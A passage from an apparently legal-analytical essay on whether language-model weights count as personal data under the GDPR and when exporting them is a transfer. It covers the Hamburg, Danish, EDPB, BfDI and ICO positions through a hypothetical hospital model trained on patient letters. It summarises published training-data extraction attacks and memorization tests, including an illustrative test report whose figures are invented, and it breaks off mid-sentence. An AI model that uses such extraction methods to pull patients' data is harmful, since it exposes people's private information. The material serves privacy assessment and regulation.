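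In one case from the same analysis, a correct-looking answer did not show that the model had stored the fact. Asked for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems, GPT-4o gave 9, 14 or 3 October 1987, depending on the randomness setting. It seemed to have stored a month and a year and to be guessing the day. When the question used his full first name, Maximilian, it gave 11 October with fairly high probability. These informal trials used only a handful of questions, but they suggest a practical check. If the model gives the same detail however the question is worded, and the question does not supply that detail, the model has probably linked it to the person.

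A link between Mme Durand's name and an ectopic pregnancy is hard to describe as a pattern of language, because it is a fact about her. The medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested had learned some sensitive diagnoses from the patients' own records. The GDPR also does not require a label like a vehicle number. Under Article 4(1), a person can be identified "in particular" by an identifier, so an identifier is one way to identify someone but not a requirement.

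The SRB judgment also makes a narrow reading of "relating to" harder to defend. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects before concluding that they related to the people who wrote them. But the comments were readable text, so the ruling does not settle whether a model's weights can relate to someone.

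### New text, compressed files and encrypted files

The Commissioner next argues that a model calculates its output one token at a time, rather than retrieving a stored entry as a database does, and that nobody can ever reconstruct the whole training set from the model.

Some databases also assemble their answers. VISCHER gives the example of a graph database, which stores separate pieces of information and the links between them, and combines the pieces when a user asks a question. The answer may never have existed in that form before, but the database can still hold personal data.

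Compressed and encrypted files raise a similar objection. Neither contains a record that a person can read, yet a hospital that emailed an encrypted patient file to Boston along with the password would plainly have sent the patient's data. The Commissioner answers the point about encryption in a footnote. Encryption matches each original text with exactly one encrypted text, so the right key restores everything. For every message *m* and key *k*,

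Decrypt(*k*, Encrypt(*k*, *m*)) = *m*

Unlike encryption, training cannot be reversed with a key. Different training sets could in principle produce the same weights, and no procedure recovers the complete set of texts from the weights.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to the training set as a whole, while data protection law protects each patient separately. To recover Mme Durand's letter, someone needs only a prompt that makes the model likely to produce it, even if every other letter is lost. Training is more like compression that discards detail than like encryption. A heavily compressed photograph of her cannot be restored to the original, but her face may still be recognisable.

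How much detail a model loses depends partly on its size relative to its training text, and the hospital group's model could be larger than the text it was trained on.

The comparison with encryption also gives Hamburg's view some support. Under the SRB judgment, an encrypted file may not be personal data for someone with no reasonable way of getting the key. VISCHER treats the prompt as the key to a model. A company that uses a model only to edit its own brochures is unlikely to enter a prompt that produces a stranger's details, so for that company the model would hold no personal data. But the provider of a public chatbot has to expect questions about well-known people.

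This position avoids the extremes, but it relies heavily on whether users have any interest in asking. VISCHER takes that factor partly from Swiss case law, while Recital 26 lists cost, time and technology but not interest. A user's lack of interest is also a weak safeguard for a hospital that gives its weights away, because the American partner may want only help with phrasing now but can enter any prompt later. A relative can put together a revealing prompt from an appointment reminder, whereas nobody can guess a good encryption key.

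### How much effort extraction takes

The Commissioner has a further argument in case personal data can be extracted. Under *Breyer*, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the paper suggests that extracting training data may be both. An attacker needs expertise and time, as well as the original training data to tell real text from invented text. Developers improve their defences after each published attack. Anyone who deliberately gets around those defences may be committing an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code.

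Hamburg's argument stretches *Breyer* somewhat. The German government already had Breyer's IP address in its logs, and the only question was how hard it would be to find his name. Hamburg applies the same limit to the earlier step of getting the information out of the model. VISCHER similarly calls the prompt a means of identification, so the two sides disagree less about the test than about how much effort is needed.

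The Commissioner's main source on the effort attacks require is a 2024 survey by Das and colleagues, which the paper cites five times. The Commissioner also cites the 2021 experiment in which Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2, and the 2023 attack by Nasr and colleagues on ChatGPT. Nasr's team put the cost of one attack at only 200 dollars. The Commissioner replies that this covers the queries but not the researchers' expertise and time, or comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Citing Maini and colleagues (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2020), the Commissioner sets aside membership inference because it concerns what a model was trained on and not what it stores.

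The paper's evidence was already incomplete in July 2024. The paper does not cite the 2022 study by Carlini and others that measured how memorization increases with model size and repetition. It also presents reproduction of training data as something seen in fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular task), although GPT-2 reproduced training data without any fine-tuning. Later measurements support some of the paper's claims and undermine others.

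| Hamburg's claim in 2024 | What researchers have found since |
|---|---|
| Models typically reproduce training data only under targeted attack | Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than 70 percent of a novel from each of two commercial models without having to get around their safeguards |
| A match may be a coincidence | Luo and colleagues found this often true of email addresses; Cooper and colleagues found almost no chance matches 50 tokens long |
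| Extraction takes expertise that ordinary users lack | Ronaghi and colleagues obtained passages from patients' files by prompting a medical model with the details on an appointment reminder |

Hamburg's argument about effort still looks sound for someone mentioned once or twice on the web. It is weakest for a model further trained on patient records, which the hospital group may build. The effort needed to extract data depends on the particular model and the people who can use it, so it cannot support a rule that no language model stores personal data. The assessment of that effort can also change, because under Recital 26, regulators should take technological developments into account.

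The need to check a model's output against its training data matters less outside research. A researcher needs the original text to prove that a model memorized it, but a relative who asks the model about Mme Durand can form a belief without that proof, and the belief may be correct.

The argument from criminal law depends on defences that someone has to defeat. In case B, the hospital hands over the weights without its filters, so the partner would at most have to overcome the model's refusals.

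### Storage and unlawful training

The Commissioner concludes from these arguments that a public body that keeps a language model on its own server does not need to consider data protection law for the storage itself. If the developer trained the model on personal data without a legal basis, only the developer is responsible for that violation. On this view, the hospital group's American partner could lawfully use the model even if the group had no right to train it on the letters.

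VISCHER accepts that someone who uses a model does not automatically inherit its developer's violations. But the earlier violation can continue if unlawfully used personal data remains in the model and the user keeps processing it. Hamburg's third conclusion therefore depends on its first. The EDPB drew a similar distinction in December 2024 between models that retain personal data and models that do not.

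The paper also tells organisations that run a model locally to guard against extraction by keeping the developer's safeguards and adding their own filters. This advice looks odd if the model contains no personal data. The Commissioner can reply that text becomes personal data when the model produces it, and that outputs remain regulated. But suppose a file reliably gives Mme Durand's diagnosis to anyone who enters the right details. The law would not cover that file until someone entered them, and the hospital could send it anywhere before then.

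### Denmark and Japan

Denmark's data protection authority took a similar position before Hamburg did. Its October 2023 guidance for public bodies states that an AI model is, as a clear starting point, not in itself personal data ("en AI-model som et klart udgangspunkt ikke i sig selv udgør personoplysninger", quoted in Kammeradvokaten, *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet*, 2025). The authority compares a model to a statistical report that contains only conclusions and aggregate figures.

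On 19 January 2024, the authority applied the guidance to a Danish version of case D. Sønderborg municipality wanted to publish a language model it had developed with other municipalities. They intended it for software that would find names, identity numbers and other confidential details in case files, so staff could consider removing them before releasing documents to the public. The training text came from municipal websites and included the names, addresses and phone numbers of employees and politicians. The authority decided that publishing the model was, as a starting point, outside data protection law.

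The authority warned that a successful attack on the model might amount to a personal data breach, and that the municipality should then secure the model or take it offline. But it held that the risk of a malicious attack did not make the model personal data. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 26, which counts means of identifying someone that other people are reasonably likely to use. *Breyer* excludes means that are illegal or disproportionately difficult, but someone has to show that a particular attack is one or the other.

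The comparison with a statistical report holds only if the figures are aggregates. The sales formula fitted to only two years of records was not an aggregate, because it reproduced the exact figures. Sønderborg's model also learned from text that was already public. The decision is less reassuring for a hospital whose letters are confidential and whose model writes text.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission takes the view, in its questions and answers on the country's personal information law, that learned parameters are not personal information as long as no correspondence remains between them and a particular individual. This condition leaves room for dispute about a model that gives Mme Durand's diagnosis when someone enters her name and date of birth. On 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet approved a bill to amend the law. *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI* (渡邉, 越田 and colleagues, 2026), a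 newsletter from the Miyake law firm, says the bill does not single out generative AI, though it affects the collection of training data and the development of models.

On 3 October 2025, when Danish public bodies wanted to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the Danish state's legal adviser, Kammeradvokaten, reviewed the European positions. It still presented the Sønderborg decision as the Danish authority's practice and the July 2024 paper as Hamburg's view, but it did not advise relying on either. It concluded that the courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Copilot, including GPT-4.5. It thought public bodies could still use Copilot lawfully for the planned tasks, but it warned of some legal risk and recommended a clear plan for stopping.

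## The view that weights can hold personal data

Less than two months after Hamburg published its paper, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The regulator said that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered no in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Such a model may be anonymous, but its developer has to be able to show that it is. Under the EDPB's view, the hospital group must find out what its weights reveal before it sends them anywhere, a step it could skip under Hamburg's.

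### Why the answer was no

Some models are designed to give out personal data. The EDPB mentions a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic that voice, and any model meant to answer questions about particular people in its training data. These models are never anonymous, because they could not serve their purpose without the data. If the hospital group built a model to answer doctors' questions about Mme Durand's last admission, it could be classified as not anonymous without an extraction test.

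Most models have another purpose, such as drafting discharge letters. For these, the EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when encoded in a form only a machine can read. Weights represent statistical relationships in the training data, and someone may be able to recover personal data from them, directly or by querying the model. If anyone can do so by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

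The EDPB considers what people can get out of the weights, whereas Hamburg examined the weights themselves and found only patterns of language. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data, since a model infers its answers statistically. If a model reproduced Mme Durand's letter with the wrong admission date, the error would therefore not exempt it from the law.

To reject the claim that models are always anonymous, the EDPB only had to show that personal data can be extracted from some models. It cites published extraction research, including the experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and adds that users sometimes obtain personal data by accident. It does not estimate how many models have this problem, so the opinion is not evidence about whether any particular model does.

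### Two likelihoods

For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Direct extraction is the concern when the recipient has the weights, as in cases B and D. The EDPB accepts that output filters may make queries safer but notes that they may not reduce the risk of direct extraction.

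Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer cannot rely on a low average. If a model reveals nothing about 299,999 patients but reliably gives the diagnosis of one other, it fails the test.

The EDPB also keeps an older test, which its predecessor set out in 2014 for anonymised datasets. Under that test, a dataset may count as anonymous if no one can single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer a detail about them. Any other dataset needs a thorough evaluation, and the EDPB expects models to need one by default.

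### Whose means count

A regulator has to consider the means available to the developer and to "another person", which includes people who were never supposed to have the model. Recital 26 lists cost, time and technology as factors, and the EDPB adds how unusual the training records are, who will have access to the model, and what else those people know or could find out.

The same weights can therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. The EDPB contrasts a model that only employees can use with one that an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and says that regulators may expect different levels of testing. This favours case C over case D. But the developer must also consider unintended reuse or disclosure, so a hospital that offers only hosted access must still consider what would happen if someone stole the weights.

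The SRB judgment came nine months later and supports the opinion's attention to context. It may also limit the opinion, because somebody else's ability to identify a patient may not be enough to make the weights personal data in the American partner's hands.

### What a developer has to document

The EDPB gives regulators a list of evidence to look for, and says that no item on it is conclusive by its presence or absence. Part of the list concerns how the developer built the model:

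- which sources it chose and which it excluded;
- whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and if it rejected them, why;
- what it filtered out before training;
- whether it used training methods that reduce memorization, in particular differential privacy.

The developer should also keep records of audits and code reviews, the advice of its data protection officer, and a description of the attacks it prepared for. Test reports should state who tested the model, when, how and with what result.

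The EDPB wants to see the ratio of the amount of training data to the number of parameters, with an analysis of its effect. This is awkward for the hospital group because its model's ratio could fall in the range where Morris and colleagues' membership test worked.

A regulator can find a developer in breach of the GDPR without evidence that its model memorized any data. If the regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability, which is the requirement to be able to demonstrate compliance.

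### A test report for the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital group trained its model on letters about 300,000 patients, after software had replaced the names and addresses. It then ran three tests on the model and got the results below. The figures are invented, but a hospital could run all three tests.

| Test | Patients covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the first 50 tokens of a letter and look for the next 50 | 3,000, chosen at random | No matches |
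| Enter facts a relative might know: age, town, job, week of admission | The same 3,000 | The right diagnosis for 9 patients, which a model trained without their letters did not give |
| Use the letters and the weights to find the most probable passages, then try to generate them | All 300,000 | Passages that an acquaintance could recognise, about 240 patients, within 1,000 attempts each |

The second test concerns queries. In case D, a relative of one of the nine patients could download the model and ask it about that patient, so the likelihood of disclosure is hard to call insignificant. In case C, only American staff query the model, and they have never met the patients and do not know when they were admitted. The group could argue that these staff are not reasonably likely to enter a prompt that would disclose a patient's data, and it could log their prompts as evidence.

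The third test bears on direct extraction, but the group could answer that its testers knew where to look because they had the letters. An outsider with only the weights would have to generate a great deal of text and work out which parts were real. The time and cost this would take count under the opinion, so a regulator would probably ask for a further test by testers who have the weights but not the letters. Until the group has run one, it should not describe the model as anonymous in case B. In case D, the nine patients already rule out that description.

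A model that is not anonymous can still be lawful. The GDPR applies to it, so the group needs a legal basis for storing and sharing the weights. Because the retained data is medical, the group also needs an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data, which the opinion does not address. Jameson's *Mind the gap* describes later draft guidelines on web scraping, in which the EDPB accepts that sensitive data collected incidentally may fall outside the ban, case by case. One condition is that the collection was unintentional, which a hospital that trains on its own patients' letters cannot meet.

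Whether a model retains personal data also matters to other organisations that later deploy it. If it does, the EDPB expects them to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not affect its later use. Under Hamburg's view, deployers would never need to make this check.

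### A threshold without a number

The EDPB does not say whether nine patients in 3,000 (0.3 percent) or 240 in 300,000 (0.08 percent) is insignificant. In one paragraph, it says a regulator needs sufficient evidence that personal data "cannot" be extracted with reasonable means, but its summary a few paragraphs later requires only that the likelihood be insignificant. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warned that national authorities could diverge because they do not always agree on the general principles of anonymisation.

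The EDPB defends its approach by arguing that the technology changes quickly and that models differ too much for one rule. The word "insignificant" comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Breyer*, which gave no number either. A fixed percentage would have another drawback, because the few patients a model exposes may well be those with the rarest diseases, who are the easiest to recognise. Still, the critics are right that a hospital can produce every document on the list and not know what the regulator will decide.

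Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on 10 July to gather practical evidence. The BfDI started from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in substance. The commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, said she needed help from providers and researchers to avoid unrealistic and unclear rules.

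Two of her staff presented the results in January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026). The office had evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. A sixth said that language models are always anonymous, a sixth that they never are, and two thirds that it depends on the risk in context. One public body that considered them always anonymous made much the same argument about tokens as Hamburg, which the two officials noted contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Another public body said that a model could be anonymous if its training data was, if the developer used methods such as differential privacy, and if extraction attacks failed. It thought meeting these conditions was so unrealistic that it treats all language models as not anonymous.

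Respondents disagreed just as much about the risk of extraction. 37 percent called it real or high, 27 percent called it low, and 9 percent held that nothing extracted counts as personal data because the model generates it anew. These answers show that the people who have to apply the threshold read it very differently, though thirty self-selected submissions cannot establish which side is right.

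Trade associations objected to the premise that weights can hold personal data. Bitkom argues in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models are not databases and that training serves to learn patterns. The internet industry association eco compares using a trained model to using anonymised data, because models usually have no access to the raw data after training and their outputs contain no personal information. Models do usually lack that access, but this does not matter if the weights have retained the information in the raw data. The claim about outputs is wrong for some models, including the medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested.

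The digital policy association D64 raised a better objection. The BfDI had said that full anonymisation is not usually reliable for AI models, given the amount of data involved. D64's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) replies that strict anonymisation could deprive language models of their central ability to represent and connect knowledge about the real world. This is a real drawback for a general-purpose model, since users expect it to be able to name the French president. A hospital's model needs information about ectopic pregnancies, but it does not need the fact that Mme Durand had one.

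### What a passed test proves

No test can show that every possible attack will fail. The EDPB concedes this and tells regulators that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks.

Part of the problem is statistical. The hospital's first test found no matches among 3,000 patients. If the true share of exposed patients is *p*, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is

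(1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.1 percent and *n* = 3,000, the chance of a clean result is about 5 percent. A clean result therefore makes a share much above 0.1 percent unlikely, but it does not exclude a smaller one, and 0.1 percent of 300,000 patients is 300 people. Since the EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person, a sample is a poor basis for claiming anonymity.

A hospital can solve this part because it has all the letters, and calculating the probability of every letter takes less computing than a single pass of training. But it cannot try every prompt. The relative's facts in the second test exposed nine patients whom the standard test had missed, and other facts might expose more patients.

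The German respondents also split over methods of estimating the risk, according to Bortnikov and Gosten's figures. In a third of the answers, respondents rated the remaining risk as extremely low. In 28 percent they said such methods reveal little about anonymity, and in another 28 percent they said no tool finds every risk.

Regulators reply that the law does not require proof that extraction is impossible. The standard covers only means reasonably likely to be used, and a regulator can weigh the tests together with how the developer built the model. This answer is reasonable, but it is strongest when the design evidence does not depend on guessing which attacks people will try. Differential privacy is the main example, because its guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The opinion singles out this method but gives no value for ε, the parameter that sets the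 strength of the protection, so the threshold is still unspecified.

Better tools would at least make the test reports comparable. In June 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, began the PANAME project with the national cybersecurity agency, the research institute Inria and others to build a software library for auditing whether models leak training data. If two hospitals ran the same attacks on their models with the same settings, a regulator could rank the models by how much they leak, but it would still have to decide how little a model must leak to count as anonymous.

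Test results also go out of date as the technology available to attackers improves. In case C the hospital can retest each year and withdraw a model that starts to fail. In case D it can also retest, but it cannot recall the copies.

### Access and erasure

If weights hold personal data, the people concerned have rights over it. They can ask what the model holds about them and have it corrected or deleted. Critics argue that nobody can honour these requests for a file of eight billion numbers, and some conclude that lawmakers cannot have meant the law to cover such a file.

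Bortnikov and Gosten accept most of the technical point. It is hard to establish whether a model contains a particular person's data, especially without the training set, and the model's answers are unreliable evidence because it may invent them. For erasure there are three options, none of them good:

- **Delete the data from the training set and train again.** This removes the data, but respondents considered it too expensive to do for each request.
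- **Alter the finished weights so that the model forgets.** Researchers are still testing this technique, known as machine unlearning. One respondent pointed out that deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse would not remove the character from a model that has seen countless copies and references. In a hospital, removing the discharge letter leaves the same diagnosis in the referral and the follow-up notes.
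- **Stop the data from coming out, with a filter or by training the model to withhold it.** About three quarters of the respondents favoured measures at this level. The presentation describes this as treating the symptoms, and as the only option that is practical at present.

A filter may satisfy Mme Durand in case C, but not in cases B and D, where it does not travel with the weights.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the position in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that people's rights extend to personal data in the model itself, as well as in training data and outputs. Some developers had pointed to Article 11 of the UK's version of the GDPR, which relaxes several of these duties when an organisation cannot identify the person asking. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* reports that the ICO wants organisations to assess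 this case by case. Those that cannot identify someone must tell the person so and offer an easy way to supply more information.

That reply is stronger than it first appears. A hospital cannot search its weights for Mme Durand, but if it still has her letter, or she supplies a copy, it can run the probability test on the letter and tell her whether the model has probably memorized it. Erasure remains the weak point, but whether data is personal has never depended on how hard it is to delete. For example, mixing patient records into a file that cannot be edited does not make them anonymous.

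According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO said on 8 October 2026 that current training practices still make it hard to comply with UK data protection law, and that it was raising the problem with the government. It also announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Jameson notes that the expectations the ICO published the same day treat models and personal data as a separate topic, alongside transparency, lawful basis, people's rights and sensitive data.

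When a model's weights are open, a person may first struggle to find out where their data has gone, because people train such models further or merge them with others and publish the results. In August 2026 the CNIL released a new version of Genmod, a tool that shows which openly published models derive from which others. If the hospital group had published its weights and later learned that they exposed Mme Durand, Genmod could help it find the published models derived from them. The tool cannot show which of those models still retain her letter, or find unpublished copies.

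### Supervision without a ruling on weights

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for the EDPB's opinion, but its own work shows that a regulator can do a lot without deciding whether weights hold personal data. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which the commission published in September, covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily before they launch a product in Europe, and the commission tries to influence the design while it can still change. The report's observations on AI come under six headings (transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions), none of which is the status of weights.

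This makes sense for a product that a company trains and offers in Europe. Training on personal data and giving answers that contain it are both regulated in any case, so the regulator can require changes to either. The hospital group's problem in cases B and D is different because only the weights cross the border.

### The proposal to change the definition

All these positions interpret the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the definition itself, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. (The similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI is a separate proposal about the EU's AI Act, on which the EDPB and EDPS gave a joint opinion in January 2026, as the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page records.)

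Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission presented the change as writing the Court's case law into the statute.

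The first part is close to the SRB judgment, but the second departs from what the Court said there about passing data to recipients who can identify the people it describes. If the hospital's model has retained recognisable passages about patients, the two versions would apply to its weights as follows.

| Who holds the weights | Existing definition, after the SRB judgment | Commission's proposal |
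|---|---|---|
| The hospital group, which still has the letters | Personal data | Personal data |
| An American partner with no reasonable way to identify a patient | Possibly not personal data | Not personal data |
| The same partner, when it passes the weights to someone who can identify patients | Personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the partner | Personal data for the recipient only |

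The change would matter most for open-weight models. The operator of a website that hosts thousands of them, and who could not identify anyone in their training data, would no longer have to consider what visitors might extract. The EDPB's instruction to consider unintended third parties would have much less effect on such intermediaries.

In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it goes beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to a related power for the Commission to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. Their reading of the case law on later recipients is the better one.

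The Commission cannot change the definition alone, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt the amendment. Regulators must apply the existing definition unless an amended one takes effect. The hospital group would gain little from the change anyway, because as long as it keeps the letters, it can recognise its own patients in whatever the model has retained.

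## When moving a model counts as transferring personal data

Even if a model's weights hold personal data, the GDPR's export rules apply only if sending the weights abroad counts as a transfer. Those rules, in Chapter V, set conditions for transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but the GDPR does not define "transfer". Regulators use a test from the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). Its worked examples cover online shops, staff records and business trips, but not AI models.

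### The EDPB's three criteria

A transfer takes place when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The GDPR applies to what an organisation, the exporter, does with the personal data.
2. The exporter sends that data to another organisation, the importer, or makes it available in some other way.
3. The importer is outside the European Economic Area, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

The importer must be a controller or a processor, which is a company that handles data on a controller's instructions. An employee is neither, so no transfer takes place in the EDPB's example of a Polish company's employee who flies to India and opens company records on his laptop. Two companies in the same corporate group, however, count as separate organisations. JD Supra's *Updated EU Data Transfers Guidance* notes that the EDPB also describes safeguards for data that an organisation processes abroad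 without a transfer, so the Polish company still has to protect the laptop.

An exporter can make data available without sending a file. The EDPB's examples include opening an account for someone or giving them the password to a file. The EDPB also treats remote access from abroad as a transfer, even if the data only appears on a screen.

The French hospital group is subject to the GDPR and its partner is in the United States, so the question in cases A to C is whether the group makes personal data available to the partner. In case D, it is also unclear who the importer is.

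### Training in an American data centre

In case A, the group sends its patient letters to another company's data centre in the United States. That is a transfer as soon as the letters arrive, whatever the finished model retains.

The group would not avoid this by keeping the letters on a server in France and having the partner's engineers log in from Boston to run the training, as the TikTok case shows. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) investigated how TikTok handled European users' data between July 2020 and May 2023. TikTok said it stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and that staff of its Chinese sister companies only viewed it remotely. It argued that Chinese authorities had no legal right to demand data stored outside China. The commission answered that once staff in China opened the data, computers in China were processing it.

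The commission fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025. Of this, €485 million was for failing to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and €45 million was for failing to tell users about the transfers. That month TikTok admitted that some of the data had been on servers in China after all, and in July the commission opened a separate inquiry into the storage there.

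TikTok and the Irish regulator disagreed about whether the safeguards for remote access were good enough. TikTok itself had described the access as a transfer, so the decision is a weaker precedent than PPC Land's headline suggests. The article, *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer*, called the decision a landmark.

TikTok appealed on 11 grounds and lost most of them. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Irish High Court upheld both infringements in June 2026. But the court cancelled the orders that would have stopped the transfers, because the commission had refused to consider a late expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, made no difference. The commission must now reconsider, and *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China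 data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime. The fine is not final either, because on 29 July the High Court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

A transfer to the United States is often lawful. The European Commission decided in 2023 that American companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect data adequately, and Mondaq's *Data Transfers in 2025* reports that a court challenge to that decision, the *Latombe* case, failed. Only organisations under the jurisdiction of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can certify, which generally excludes non-profit hospitals and universities. If the partner cannot certify, the group will usually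 need a transfer contract.

### Sending the weights

In case B, the group sends a file to a recipient it has chosen, so a transfer takes place if the file holds personal data. In Hamburg's view, the file never holds personal data. Under the EDPB's opinion, that depends on the anonymity test, so the group's extraction results determine whether Chapter V applies.

This can be a transfer even if the partner never extracts anything. If the group posted a hard drive of patient letters to Boston, it would have transferred the letters even if the partner left the drive in a drawer. The same is true of a weights file from which the partner could realistically recover Mme Durand's diagnosis.

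Exporting a model's weights can transfer personal data about far fewer people than exporting the letters it was trained on. If someone could recover passages about 240 of the 300,000 patients, the group would be exporting data about those 240 people. The other patients' letters also shaped the weights, but if nothing about those patients is recoverable, the file contains no personal data about them. The group cannot be sure that its tests have found everyone, so it would be sensible to write the contract as if any of the 300,000 could be affected.

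### If only the sender could extract the data

The hospital's testers found those 240 patients using the original letters. If a further test showed that nobody could find them without the letters, then after the SRB judgment the weights might be personal data for the group, which has the letters, but not for the partner, which doesn't. It is unsettled whether sending the weights to the partner would still be a transfer.

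The partner could argue that it is not. Chapter V exists so that people keep their protection when their data leaves Europe, and a recipient that cannot identify anyone poses little danger to them. Such a recipient also could not answer a patient's request for access.

But the duty to comply with Chapter V falls first on the sender, and in the SRB case the Court judged one of the sender's duties from the sender's own position. The SRB had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, and the Court held that this duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify who wrote them. The EDPB took a similar approach to transfers in its 2021 recommendations on protecting exported data. It gave the example of a researcher who sends coded records abroad and keeps the key in Europe, and treated this as a transfer that the coding made acceptable.

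No court has applied either argument to weights. The argument from the sender's duties is stronger, partly because the partner's position can change. The partner might later treat some of the same patients, acquire copies of their letters, or pass the weights to someone who has them. The group can guard against this with little effort by signing a transfer contract that forbids the partner from looking for the letters.

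### A transfer contract for a file of weights

The usual contract is the set of standard contractual clauses that the European Commission published in 2021. The parties choose the version that fits their roles and fill in the annexes, but they may not weaken the text. The law firm Paul Hastings points out that the Commission intended the clauses only for importers whose processing falls outside the GDPR. An American hospital that uses the model on its American patients meets that condition.

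The clauses are written for an importer that can find, correct and delete individual records. The Commission has published no version for model weights, so the group would have to work out what each obligation means for a file of eight billion numbers.

| What the clauses require | What this could mean for weights |
|---|---|
| A description of the data and the people concerned | A list of what the extraction tests recovered, such as diagnoses and dates of admission, and about what kinds of patient |
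| Use only for the agreed purpose | Permission to draft letters with the model, and a ban on trying to extract training data |
| Correction and erasure | The group tests for the patient's letter, retrains if necessary and sends a replacement file |
| Limits on passing the data on | The same limits on any version that the partner trains further or merges with another model |
| Return or deletion when the contract ends | Deletion of the original, the backups and every derived model that may still hold patient data |

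Erasure requests are the hardest to carry out. The partner has no letters to test with, so the group has to do the work. To avoid retraining for each request, the parties could agree to collect requests and replace the model once or twice a year, but a regulator might not accept that delay for medical data.

A contract binds the partner but not the American government. Since the Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, exporters that rely on the clauses must also assess whether the destination country's law and practice would make them ineffective. The Irish High Court rejected TikTok's argument that an exporter need only satisfy itself that the protection is adequate. According to Arthur Cox, the court held that the exporter must be able to demonstrate this, and that a regulator can find an infringement by pointing to a gap in the assessment without studying the foreign law itself.

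The most likely gap in the hospital group's assessment is that it covers the partner's servers, passwords and encryption but not extraction. TikTok made a similar mistake. Its assessments left out the risk of data being cached on local machines in China, according to Bateman's notes to his podcast episode *Data transfers at the Irish courts*.

A useful assessment would first consider what someone holding the weights could recover, and then who in the United States could demand the file. American surveillance law allows intelligence agencies to compel certain communications providers to hand over data, and these may include the cloud company that hosts the partner's copy. The European Commission has examined those powers, and the EDPB said in 2023 that exporters using contracts could rely on its findings. Exporters to China have no such findings to rely on. TikTok conceded in its assessment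 that parts of Chinese law rule out protection equivalent to the EU's, so it had to base its case on technical measures.

Encryption is of limited use as a technical measure because, although it protects the weights on the way to Boston and on the partner's disk, the partner ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. The steps the group takes before export to prevent memorization are more reliable. If they work well enough, the weights contain no personal data and the group no longer needs the contract.

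### Access to weights and access to answers

In case C the weights stay in France, but one form of hosted access lets an American engineer administer the server. The engineer can then copy the weights or calculate the probability of any passage. If the weights hold personal data, this access is a transfer for the same reason as in case B, and the TikTok decision suggests that a regulator would treat it as one even though the server is in France.

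Ordinary users only type prompts and read answers. It is unclear whether the group makes personal data available to them whenever they *could* obtain it, or only when an answer contains it. A database login makes every record behind it available, including those nobody opens, but a model's user needs a prompt that brings the data out. If the American staff are not reasonably likely to enter such a prompt, because they know nothing about the patients, the group has a good argument that giving them accounts is not in itself a transfer.

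Once an answer containing her diagnosis appears on a screen in Boston, the group has transferred the diagnosis, whether or not anyone saves the answer. According to Bateman's account of the TikTok ruling, data that sat briefly in the memory of an engineer's laptop in Beijing had been processed in China.

Three common arrangements can involve a transfer even if the model has memorized nothing:

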